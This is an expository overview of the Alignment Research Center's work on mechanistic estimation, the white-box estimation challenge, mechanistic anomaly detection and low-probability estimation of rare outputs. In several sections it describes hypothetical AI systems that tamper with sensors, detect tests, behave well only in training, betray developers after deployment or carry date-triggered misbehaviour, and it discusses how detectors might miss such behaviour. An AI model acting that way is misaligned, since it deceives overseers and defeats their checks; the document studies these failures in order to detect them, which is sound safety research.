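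The matching sampling principle in turn limits computing time, which surprise accounting ignores. A fact that follows from earlier facts adds no surprise, however long it takes to derive. Under the principle, the derivation can take no longer than 1/ε² runs.

Hilton's Boolean circuit illustrates these differences. It always outputs TRUE, so sampling has no error, and an estimate matches sampling only if it is exactly 1. The explanation "the final gate is an OR" gives an estimate of 0.75. An explanation that leaves out the AND gate at the end of one half gives 0.875. Neither matches sampling, so the omission brings no benefit under the principle, although it improved the score in bits.

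The 9-bit explanation in which every gate in the top half is an OR does better. It covers 255 of the 256 inputs, so the estimator can make its estimate exact by running the circuit once, on the remaining input. Surprise accounting counted that last output as 1 bit of luck, whereas here the estimator computes it. If a second mechanism produced that output, the estimate would still be exact, but the explanation wouldn't include the mechanism.

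### Estimates for random half-spaces

ARC's first success was on the geometric problem of how often a random point in *n*-dimensional space lies on the positive side of all *k* randomly chosen directions. This is equivalent to asking how often a network with one ReLU layer outputs all zeros.

If k directions are all perpendicular, a random point is on the positive side of all of them with probability 1/2ᵏ. Otherwise, the probability depends on the angles between them. For two directions, it is a quarter at 90 degrees and a third at 60 degrees. With many directions, there is generally no simple formula for it.

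The method described by the Alignment Research Center adds one direction at a time. It keeps a polynomial that approximates the condition "on the positive side of every direction so far". At each step it multiplies this polynomial by the condition for the next direction, then replaces the product with its best approximation of degree at most *d*. After the last direction, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. In *n* dimensions, *d* is the largest degree for which *n*ᵈ is no more than the number of random samples allowed. With 100 dimensions and a million samples, *d* is 3.

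ARC says this approach competes with sampling in theory and in practice, and that it also works for random logic formulas and for the permanents of matrices whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. It does not yet cover directions chosen by a learning algorithm, or random directions drawn from an arbitrary normal distribution.

### Wide networks with random weights

The strongest result so far is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks built entirely from layers like those described earlier. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) gave every layer the same width, *n* neurons, and drew every weight at random from a normal distribution. They estimated each network's average output over standard normal inputs without running the network on any input.

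Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, in which the difficult step is ReLU. They approximate its effect by a series in powers of the covariance between two neurons, cut off after a few terms. In a wide network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√*n*, where *n* is the width. At a width of 256 that is about 1/16. Its square is about 1/256 and its cube about 1/4,096, so the later terms shrink quickly.

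But the variance of a single neuron doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. If the method cuts off the series there too, the resulting error remains however wide the network is. The fix is to separately handle statistics in which the same neuron appears more than once, by expanding powers of its activation. When the researchers removed this fix and a smaller correction, the error stopped falling with width and the method no longer kept up with sampling.

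With the fix, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/*n*ᴷ in wide networks. Each additional order divides the squared error by about *n* and multiplies the computation by about *n*. Sampling improves at the same rate, since *n* times as many runs also divide its squared error by *n*. Any advantage of cumulant propagation over sampling therefore stays about the same as K grows. Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version is at least as efficient as sampling, up to a constant factor. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly is about *n* times faster than sampling if the target squared error is on the order of 1/*n*² or smaller. The proofs cover networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and they don't give guarantees for any particular width.

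The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide. The researchers treated the average of 2³⁴ runs (about 17 billion) as the true value, and compared the methods by the number of arithmetic operations each used.

| Hidden layers (width 256) | Compact versions compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse once they track fourth-order cumulants |

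Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads inputs evenly instead of drawing them at random, improved on ordinary sampling by only a factor of 1 to 10. Cumulant propagation's advantage was even larger for rare outputs.

Depth is the method's main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of one run, is at most a constant times (L/*n*)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth would then multiply this bound by 8 when K = 3. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow networks when the target error is tiny. The method's advantage is only in the number of arithmetic operations. It often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC hasn't tried to make its code efficient on real hardware.

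### The estimation challenge

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) then invited outside contestants to improve on ARC's methods for random MLPs. Each entry is a program that reads a network's weights and estimates the average activation of every neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd, the contest platform, multiplies an entry's squared error by the share of the compute budget it used, with a minimum value for that share, and the lowest score wins. The organizers expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, but the rules also allow sampling.

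The Phase 1 networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best-performing methods on them tended to be variations of random sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), by the participant jamesrahenry, is a more detailed digest of the teams' write-ups, prepared with the help of a language model. Its figures are the teams' own, and the organizers had not yet announced results on unseen networks. A final rescoring had removed two entries at the top of the leaderboard because their errors were lower than any published technique could explain.

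Several strong entries ran each network on a fixed set of about 66,000 input points, spread evenly in all directions. One team found that random inputs gave 2.4 times the squared error of such a set. The same team built an improved cumulant method whose error in the last layer was 77% lower than that of ordinary third-order cumulant propagation, but still about eight times that of the evenly spread points. Mechanistic calculation was more useful as a supplement to sampling. When the team used an analytical estimate of the first nine layers to correct its sampling method, the squared error fell by 17.6%.

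Another participant tested how much better estimates of means and covariances could help by giving a program the true values at every layer, which a real entry would not have. The program would still have placed only about fifth.

For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. The ratio L/*n* fell from 1/8 to 1/64, so under the conjectured formula the limit on the error at K = 3 is 512 times smaller. During this phase, *Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, described a third-order cumulant method that ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard and used about a quarter of the compute budget. That rank is provisional because the final ranking depends on a fresh set of networks. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026, and winners were due to be announced on November 15.

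The change of network shape seems to have made cumulant methods competitive with random sampling again. But ARC chose that shape to favor them, and the Phase 1 result suggests they may do worse on deeper networks.

### Beating sampling without being mechanistic

The contest also showed that a method can beat random sampling by choosing better inputs, without being mechanistic. This was a problem for an attempt to replace the word "mechanistic" with something exact. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by a small margin.

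The margin comes from adding up the squared errors over increasing budgets. For sampling, the squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite. If this had been true, researchers or their AI systems could have searched for estimators with that formal property, hoping they would be mechanistic.

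ARC found estimators with this property for several problems, including the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula. But in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related statement, so the main conjecture is very likely false. ARC checked the counterexample with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Hilton and colleagues also note that quasi-Monte Carlo methods often have the same property without being mechanistic, so the property would have been an imperfect substitute.

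ARC regards the counterexample as only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, which it doesn't contradict. But the principle still contains an undefined word, and the attempt to remove it took about a person-year. ARC now calls that attempt a strategic mistake, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon be able to solve such a formal problem.

### Trained networks are the goal

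Networks with random weights are the easy case because they have no learned structure to explain, so the explanation can be empty. The results on half-spaces and wide MLPs therefore test the estimator but not the use of explanations. ARC compares these results to the base case of a proof by induction. It expects the inductive step, in which the estimator keeps up as training changes the weights, to be much harder.

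Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide, adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce a mechanistic estimate of its error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and a network stops being random as it learns.

ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights, in 2025, used networks with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer were random, and only the weights out of it were trained. Cumulant propagation isn't reliable for these networks because the low-order cumulants may not be the ones that matter most after training.

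ARC instead approximated the network's output, before its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation supplies the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believed it could collect during training. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series of combinations of those coefficients. ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for layers that were merely large. ARC describes this setting as fairly narrow, and the networks are far simpler than the recurrent ones in AlgoZoo. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because recurrent networks use the same weights at every step.

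One idea for deeper trained networks builds on the notion of sophistication. The explanation would describe a distribution of weights from which the trained weights are a typical draw, just as Hilton's circuit is a typical draw from circuits with mirrored halves. The estimator would treat the rest as random. ARC doesn't think the idea works exactly as stated. A network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the structure worth describing might then be in the scrambled result.

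Real inputs are a further difficulty, since what people type into a chatbot is very different from a standard normal distribution. ARC accepts some sampling to learn about these inputs. Winer thinks this is safe as long as the analysis of the model is mechanistic, because the inputs were not shaped to look good to overseers, as the model may have been during training.

Using samples to fit an explanation can also be more efficient than counting outcomes directly. Suppose we want to know how often inputs are above zero, and they follow a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean. If the true mean is 0, counting cases in T samples gives an expected squared error of 0.25/T. Using the same samples to estimate the mean, then calculating the answer from the bell curve, reduces this to about 0.16/T. But the improvement depends on knowing the shape of the distribution, which nobody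 knows for a chatbot's inputs. ARC has spent little time on this problem.

The conjecture covers far more than these cases. As Wu and colleagues point out, it would imply that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, given the record of how each was trained. But Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem in which an estimator has to account for structure in the weights. He thinks that good toy examples would be major progress, and that continued failure to find them would be a serious warning sign.

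## Using leftover surprise to detect a second mechanism

If we had a good explanation of a large model's behavior and could score it in bits, the score might reveal a second cause of the model's good behavior. Whether it would depends partly on whether the model ever misbehaves. An invented example shows why.

A model gets 1,000 prompts and behaves well on 990 of them. The proposed explanation is that it has a benign goal but slips at random on 1% of prompts. Each good response then has 0.0145 bits of surprise and each slip has log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so the whole record has 14.4 + 66.4 = 80.8 bits. Nearly all of this is surprise about which prompts the model slipped on. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten prompts out of 1,000, so identifying the actual ten takes 77.8 bits. The other 3 bits reflect the 13% chance of getting exactly ten slips.

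Now a researcher finds a part of the network that switches off the good behavior when a prompt mentions that logging is disabled. The ten prompts that mention this are the ten that went wrong. If describing this part adds 30 bits to the explanation, and the new explanation predicts the behavior on every prompt with certainty, the total falls by about 51 bits. The leftover surprise was a sign of structure that the first explanation had missed. If instead 20 prompts mentioned disabled logging and the model misbehaved on half of them, the new explanation would leave 20 bits of surprise, one for each of those prompts, and the total would still fall by about 31 bits.

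If the slips are random, nobody is likely to find an explanation much shorter than 80.8 bits. 30-bit explanations can pick out at most 2³⁰ (about a billion) sets of ten prompts, and the chance that a random set is among them is less than one in 200 trillion. Even a saving of 10 bits would happen by luck about once in a thousand tries. This calculation assumes that the 30 bits include the cost of choosing this explanation over others like it, which Hilton's accounting doesn't always include. The figure of 30 also depends on the reference class.

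A structured residual isn't necessarily dangerous. The ten slips might have come on the ten Welsh prompts because the model learned little Welsh, and describing that part of the network might also take 30 bits. The score would be the same, and someone would still have to work out what kind of mechanism caused the slips.

### When nothing goes wrong

The score is much less useful if the model behaves well on all 1,000 prompts. As with the thousand safety tests, the benign and strategic accounts can then fit the record equally well. If each implies good behavior with probability 0.9999 on every prompt, each leaves only 0.14 bits of surprise, which is almost nothing to investigate. Separating them requires looking inside the network or finding new inputs on which they imply different behavior.

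An explanation can score better by leaving out a second mechanism. Consider a model with a benign goal that would produce good behavior on 99% of prompts and a test detector that produces it on the rest. Over 1,000 prompts, an explanation that mentions only the benign goal leaves 14.5 bits of surprise. Including the detector removes those bits but adds 30 bits to the explanation, so the total rises. Including it lowers the total only after about 2,070 prompts. With a million prompts, omitting it would leave about 14,500 bits, which would be hard to overlook.

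This works only if the 99% estimate comes from the network's structure. Raising it to 99.99% to match the perfect record would remove the leftover surprise without revealing the detector, but ARC's rule for mechanistic estimates forbids that adjustment.

A developer who is about to act on a model's output needs to know whether the usual mechanism produced it. Even a large residual over a million prompts doesn't show which responses to worry about. ARC proposes **mechanistic anomaly detection** as a way to check individual outputs.

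### The diamond and the cameras

The proposal grew out of a problem described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would lead to good outcomes, but others would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looked good whatever was happening. The predicted footage doesn't distinguish the two cases, but the model's internal calculations may, since it has to work out what happens to the cameras.

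Training the model to answer questions about what really happened doesn't reliably solve this problem, because people can grade its answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, a model that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports whatever the questioner would believe. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, training therefore doesn't favor either policy. (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge".) The benign and strategic models pose the same difficulty, since both could finish training with perfect scores.

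Christiano proposed a way around it in November 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. His example is a diamond in a vault, watched by several cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. The argument has five premises:

1. In a carefully prepared set of training situations, the diamond appears safe on camera because it is safe.
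2. The model's predictions in those situations have an explanation, π, in terms of its weights and inputs, and someone can find it.
3. Given a new input on which the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe, it is possible to calculate how much of that prediction π accounts for.
4. If the diamond would appear safe because of tampering, π doesn't account for the prediction.
5. If the diamond would appear safe because it is safe, π does.

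A detector could then flag every prediction that π doesn't cover, and a planner could avoid the actions that lead to flagged predictions.

The explanation has to describe the mechanism that produces the predictions. Once training is over, the weights alone determine the outputs, so it should be possible to explain the predictions without mentioning training. In a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that cameras record light reflected from an arrangement of atoms that is stable over time. One could also explain the predictions by saying that training rewarded the model for matching real footage, in which diamonds stay put. ARC calls this a teleological explanation because it appeals to the purpose the model was trained for.

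Now suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same only because the thief studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. The usual explanation, that one stable arrangement of atoms reflected the light in both frames, is false here. It would be false even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom, because the original arrangement was stable under small disturbances, but removing the diamond is a very large one. Christiano suggests that if the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason, it may be fair to say that nobody has stolen it.

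Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while Christiano's version looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. Let *f*(*x*) be a number that measures some property of the model's output on input *x*, such as how clearly the predicted video shows the diamond. On the training set, *f* varies around its average. For a new input *x*\*, we want to know how much of the difference between *f*(*x*\*) and that average comes from the same causes as the variation in training. How strange an input looks doesn't determine whether it passes this test.

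### How the test would work

No training set is perfectly clean, so a complete explanation of why the diamond appears safe would probably include tampering as a rare cause. A detector that accepted every cause in the explanation would accept tampering too. To avoid this, ARC chooses a small number ε larger than the share of bad causes in the training set. Any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases is "plausibly good". The detector flags a new case if even one plausibly good set fails to account for it.

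For example, let ε be 0.1%, and let the causes have these invented shares:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases | Can a plausibly good set leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | No |
| The lock defeats the thief | 9% | No |
| A guard stops the thief | 0.99% | No |
| The thief tampers with the cameras | 0.01% | Yes |

The detector flags tampering because the first three causes form a plausibly good set without it. It accepts a case where the guard stops the thief because omitting the guard would leave too many training cases unexplained. In effect, the detector drops the rarest parts of the explanation and checks whether the new output becomes surprising.

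The choice of ε matters because the detector would also flag the guard at 2% and would fail to flag tampering at 0.001%. If the good causes were divided into a thousand equally common kinds, each with a share of 0.1%, the detector could flag all of them. ARC thinks it could handle that problem by making ε smaller or by asking the AI for plans with the usual mix of causes.

The method also needs limits on how finely anyone can divide an explanation. If we could choose a set of causes that excluded any single case, we could always find a plausibly good set that left out the case in question. ARC wants the choice to be more like picking terms from a sum. Nobody has worked out what the terms are for a real network, whose causes overlap and interact.

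Finding π may be even harder. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats this step as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to expect it to be tractable. ARC was more hopeful about defining explanations and checking whether an explanation covers a particular case.

### A model that behaves well only in training

The same test might catch the strategic model. In ARC's version, a model that predicts videos aims to produce as many paperclips as possible. During training, it gives accurate predictions because it calculates that it needs them to survive. After deployment, it gives false predictions when they would help a robot rebellion.

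A simplified formula shows how the detector could tell these cases apart. Let *B* be the model's honest prediction, *S* the false answer that best serves its goal, and *h* a switch that is 1 when the model answers honestly and 0 when it doesn't. Its output is

*f* = *hB* + (1 − *h*)*S*.

In training, *h* is always 1, so all the variation in the output comes from *B*. When *h* is 0, the output is *S*, which variation in *B* does not explain. The detector would flag the output even if the same parts of the network calculated both answers.

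A former ARC researcher, who left in January 2025 and doubts that the plan can work, questions whether the detector would flag a strategic model's betrayal of its developers as a second mechanism. The model took whichever action best served its long-term goal in training, and it does the same when it betrays them, so by that description the betrayal happens for the usual reason. Defining the usual reason narrowly enough to exclude betrayal might produce constant false alarms.

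In the formula, the disagreement is about how to explain the switch. A good explanation has to cover it, because *h* being 1 on every training input would otherwise be a long series of coincidences. One explanation is that a cue in the input indicates training and sets *h* to 1. This doesn't apply to an input without the cue, so the detector would flag the betrayal. Another explanation is that *h* takes whatever value serves the model's goal, which covers training and deployment equally well. Both explanations can be true of the same network, and both leave almost no surprise in the training record. ARC needs a method that reliably finds the first kind.

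The former researcher also points out that the model may already have committed small, hidden acts of subversion during training. If these acts were more common than ε, the detector would treat them as normal. Raising ε would help only if someone knew roughly how common they were, and it would cause more false alarms.

If the detector works, developers can shut the model down when it flags an output and retrain the model on that input. Christiano warned that this may not be enough when a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or when people can't judge the flagged output well enough to train on it.

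The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later described a way to use anomaly detection during training. Its broader scheme relies on the catastrophe detector from the previous section, here called C, which a smarter model might learn to fool. ARC would first make C robust enough that a model could fool it only by deliberately working out how. It would then explain why C usually returns 0 in training, and build a second detector, A, that returns 1 when C returns 0 for an unusual reason. Training would minimize the average of whichever is larger, C or A. Fooling C would then be penalized as heavily as causing an obvious catastrophe, unless the model could also fool A.

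### False alarms on harmless novelty

The fifth premise, that the usual explanation covers every good outcome, is probably the weakest. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond during training. After deployment, a thief breaks in and the AI stops the thief with a clever defense. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in training. ARC thought its method could probably distinguish a clever defense from tampering. But the method may distinguish a clever defense from an uneventful day just as easily, and then the detector would flag both the defense and the tampering.

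Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of the post, thought that in important cases, people typically want things done for unusual reasons. People want very capable AI largely because it might find solutions nobody has thought of, and a detector that blocked everything new would rule those out.

The former ARC researcher gives a more extreme example, in which a thief attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. It is hard to see how any boundary could count this defense as the usual reason and still count camera tampering as unusual. The researcher expected false alarms even when a thief used a different kind of drill, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish cases. Nobody could settle the question because there was no working algorithm to test.

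The number of false alarms matters because real tampering should be rare. If one input in a million is tampered with and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every tampered input. Investigating that many might cost more than the model is worth. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that, in experiments so far, detectors seem more promising for low-stakes uses than for high-stakes ones.

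Christiano gave three answers in 2022. First, an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still do superhuman work, as long as its novel methods affected the cameras in the usual way. Second, for catching strategic models, it might be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and supervise it more closely. He put the most weight on the third, which uses more than one sensor.

Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. If the diamond is safe, for whatever reason, both sensors give normal readings, and they agree because both respond to the diamond. If a thief tampers with both sensors, their readings agree because the thief arranged it. The detector could therefore look for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but for as little as possible of their agreement.

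When the AI defends the diamond in a new way, any such explanation has to include the new defense, since that is why the diamond is still there. The rest of the explanation uses the same links as in training, from a safe diamond to a normal camera image and a normal plate reading, and these links also explain why the image and the reading agree. When a thief tampers with both the camera and the plate, an explanation can account for the image by the camera tampering and the reading by the plate tampering, and leave out that one thief did both. Under that explanation, the agreement is a coincidence, so the detector flags it. Christiano thought this was plausible for simple explanations like cumulant propagation but mostly set it aside until ARC had better explanations.

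ARC later had a related idea that relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI defends the diamond honestly and someone deletes half of its actions, the thief may succeed, but the sensors will all show that the diamond is gone. If the AI tampered with the sensors and someone deletes half of its actions, one sensor may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. A model that predicts the sensor readings could therefore be used to test a plan by predicting the readings if the AI carried out only parts of it. Contradictions among the predicted readings would be a warning of tampering.

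The former researcher thinks this is clever but raises several difficulties:

- A plan with only 20 actions has about a million subsets, so checking them all quickly becomes impossible, though a smarter search might help.
- An AI could hire people to tamper with the sensors, or build another AI to do it. Deleting parts of that plan would usually make the tampering succeed or fail as a whole.
- If a thief is trying to tamper with every camera and the AI defends them all, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras undefended. The sensors then contradict one another, and the detector flags an honest AI. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.
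- ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead of physical actions, which might help with hired tamperers. But the explanation of an honest defense includes facts such as gravity being constant, and nobody knows whether the predicted readings would still agree after someone deleted that.

ARC often studied an easier version of the problem that avoids the question of what counts as harmless novelty. A developer has a slow, trusted model, T, and trains a faster model, U, to give the same answers. An anomaly is then a case where U's answer differs from T's. The detector has to find these cases without running T, which would take too long.

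This makes the goal exact, but may not make it easier to reach. For example, T could be a chess program that searches every possible continuation, which takes an astronomically long time, and U could be a neural network that plays well. T and U often choose the same move, but the former researcher can't see how anyone would match U's activations to steps in T's search, so it is unclear how T would help to detect a deliberately bad move. Even if the method worked, it would apply only to tasks that a trusted model can already do, given enough time.

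### When different mechanisms look the same

The test also assumes that someone can tell which of two distinct mechanisms produced a given output. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the best counterexample Christiano could find comes from a test for prime numbers.

The Fermat test checks a number *n* by raising a smaller number *a* to the power *n* and dividing the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Prime numbers always pass. Most other numbers fail for some choices of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice. There are 78,498 primes below one million and only 43 Carmichael numbers.

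A number *n* passes for every *a* if it has no repeated prime factors and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each prime factor *p*. A prime number meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The smallest Carmichael number, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, meets it for a different reason, which is the coincidence that 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

Treating the test as a prime detector gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, but a search can select for the rare exceptions. If a computer looks for a multiple of 3 above 3 that passes for every *a*, it will find only Carmichael numbers. Similarly, a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good may find mostly tampering if tampering is easier than doing the job.

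Below one million, Carmichael numbers account for about 0.05% of the numbers that pass the Fermat test, so with ε at 0.1%, "*n* is prime" is plausibly a good explanation by itself. The detector should then flag 561, which is a Carmichael number. To do so, it has to establish that 561 isn't prime, which the Fermat test can't do.

Better tests, such as Miller–Rabin, can detect that 561 isn't prime by also checking smaller powers of *a*. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 561 were prime. But dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1. If *n* is prime, only numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or *n* − 1 can have squares that leave 1, and 67 is neither 1 nor 560.

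Christiano therefore had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that nobody knows how to tell apart efficiently. But the better tests date only from the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. Gradient descent might likewise find a network that works like the Fermat test even though nobody can find the better test that exposes its exceptions. For ARC's purposes, finding the better test should also be no harder than finding the original network.

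Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some exact version of the claim that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The claim is very ambitious because it covers all possible computations, and failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely.

If the claim is false, the trouble goes well beyond ARC's plan. Rewarding a model for honest answers can't work if there is no efficient way to calculate them. Interpretability would have the same problem, since no amount of insight into a network provides a fast test that doesn't exist. Christiano considered several alternatives:

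- **Harden the sensors** until fooling them is harder than doing the task. This might work for a long time, especially with other AI systems helping to check for tampering. But a sensor reading is ultimately some data in a computer, and an AI that took over could change the data. He also disliked the idea of a world in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could and only the balance of power prevented it.
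- **Look for deliberate tampering.** If the sensors are robust enough, random or merely competent actions won't fool them, and a planner has to aim at fooling them. That aim might be detectable even if the predictor treats tampering and success alike. But a planner might also find such plans without any step that distinguishes the two.
- **Check that the AI knows what is going on.** A system whose idea of a happy person was as fragile as the Fermat test's idea of a prime would be very strange. Developers could try to define "knowing", build a method that works for any tampering the AI knows about, and check that the AI understands its situation. Nobody has a definition that would support this.

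Primality may also be an unusually bad analogy. A stolen diamond leaves many traces, whereas a number's being prime leaves few, and a model good enough to plan a theft probably represents many of the diamond's traces.

### Explanations in terms of goals

Many events can be explained concisely only in terms of what someone wants. The former ARC researcher gives the example of food on store shelves. A customer expects it to be there because the store employs competent people to stock the shelves, and needs to know nothing about suppliers or trucks. Any manageable explanation of what an AI achieves in a world with many people and other AI systems will probably need steps that appeal to what someone wants. These explanations are also called teleological, but the purpose here belongs to someone acting in the world, whereas in Christiano's 2022 example it was the purpose of the model's training.

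An explanation of this kind is useless for detecting tampering by the AI that guards the diamond. "The AI is competent and wants the cameras to show the diamond" implies that the cameras will show it, perhaps with probability 0.999. The footage then has about 0.0014 bits of surprise whether the AI guarded the diamond or let it go and faked the footage. The explanation also takes few bits to state, since it skips all the details of how the AI does anything. Minimizing total surprise could therefore favor this explanation.

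Requiring mechanistic steps for the AI itself while allowing explanations by goals for everyone else doesn't solve the problem, because the AI may hire people or build another AI. The rule would then allow "The new AI is competent and wants the cameras to show the diamond," which has the same flaw. When the former researcher worked at ARC, its general answer to such questions was that an explanation only needs to include as much as the AI itself knows. The researcher never understood how to apply this, or where to draw the line on explanations by goals.

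Christiano responded to this criticism in 2026 and agreed that relying on a second AI's goals is dangerous. The first AI would be uncertain about those goals too, and an aligned AI may fail to align the systems it builds, just as it may fail at other hard tasks. ARC plans to develop methods that AIs doing research could use in the same way as human researchers. This is a reasonable limit on what ARC promises, but some other safeguard would have to deal with the hired tamperer.

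Christiano's replies to comments on *Returning to ARC* suggest a way to avoid reasoning about a model's goals. ARC's estimator would answer factual questions, such as how likely a chess program is to win a particular game, and would never report whether a model is "trying" to do something. If the program deliberately plays badly in some games, the estimate for those games should be lower, because a good explanation has to include whatever makes the program win less often. For a takeover attempt, the question would be how likely investigators would be to find something horribly wrong if they looked into the incident. Christiano expects the estimate to rise sharply when the attempt begins, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

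This turns the search for a second mechanism into a problem of estimating probabilities, which is closer to what ARC can already do for simple networks. It also avoids false alarms on harmless novelty, since investigators who looked into the nanobot battle would find the diamond in its place. But the question is still about what people would observe, so if an AI took over so thoroughly that investigators would find nothing, the estimate would stay low.

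Christiano suggests asking instead what investigators would find if someone shut down every AI system at the most revealing moment. He thinks reliable answers would provide most of what ARC wants, but he doesn't consider the approach foolproof. To close the remaining gap, the question would have to refer to the causes of what people observe, which is the problem that mechanistic anomaly detection was introduced in 2022 to solve. In June 2026, Michael Winer of ARC listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the group's plan. He wrote that it would solve both deceptive alignment (strategic good behavior) and reward hacking if it worked, but that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly put it aside while it tries to explain why models perform well.

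## Experiments on rare outputs and anomalous mechanisms

Christiano's questions about what investigators would find are questions about how often something very rare happens. **Low probability estimation** means estimating that frequency when the event is too rare to appear in any practical number of runs. Suppose a developer can run a model and its catastrophe detector only 10,000 times, and the detector never returns 1. The true rate could be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. If the model then answers 100 million prompts, the first rate would lead to about 1,000 catastrophes and the second almost certainly to none.

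Rare events can also become common when inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032 and behaves badly once it is. Testers who change the dates on old newspaper articles may not trigger the bad behavior, because other details won't fit. An estimator would need only a distribution of articles in which a convincing one is possible, which testers could create by filling in the president's name and other details at random. The estimator might then find three neurons that each check one detail and together trigger the bad behavior, even if no test article activated all three. This has the same structure as the Alignment Research Center's example of three independent conditions.

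Surprise accounting gives little reward for estimating very low rates accurately. Over 65,000 runs without a catastrophe, an estimate of one in a billion leaves about 0.0001 bits of surprise and an estimate of one in ten million leaves about 0.01. In 2024 Hilton suggested a two-stage approach. The first stage would find the explanation with the lowest total surprise for the model's average performance, which should cover most of what the model does. The second would adjust that explanation to concentrate on the rare event, much as developers fine-tune a general model for a special task, and use the result to estimate the event's probability. He offered this as an idea, and ARC was already considering objectives other than total surprise. By 2025 Hilton said that ARC had made some progress with bits of surprise but had always found it confusing to say why an explanation had to meet that particular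 standard.

### Estimating rare outputs in small models

The main experiment on trained language models is in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). A language model reads text as **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would come next. In this experiment, the model always output the token with the highest score, and one particular token was chosen as the output that stood in for a catastrophe.

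Wu and Hilton used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as hexadecimal strings, Spanish word fragments and scrambled Python code. They drew each token independently, so most inputs were gibberish. To find the true probability of each output token, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method estimated these probabilities from about 65,000 runs, so few that simple counting would usually give zero.

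**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a distribution that produces the target more often, then corrects for the change. If an input that produces the target is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, it counts 1/1,000 as much. One version made individual tokens more likely if they tended to raise the target's score. Another changed inputs one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that produce the target together. Both have to find actual inputs that produce the target.

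The main version of **activation extrapolation**, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the model's last-layer activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that matters especially for the target output and the other containing everything else. QLD then applies the presumption of independence, so that any first part can occur with any second part. This gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial activations. Sorting lets QLD count how many of them would produce the target without checking each one.

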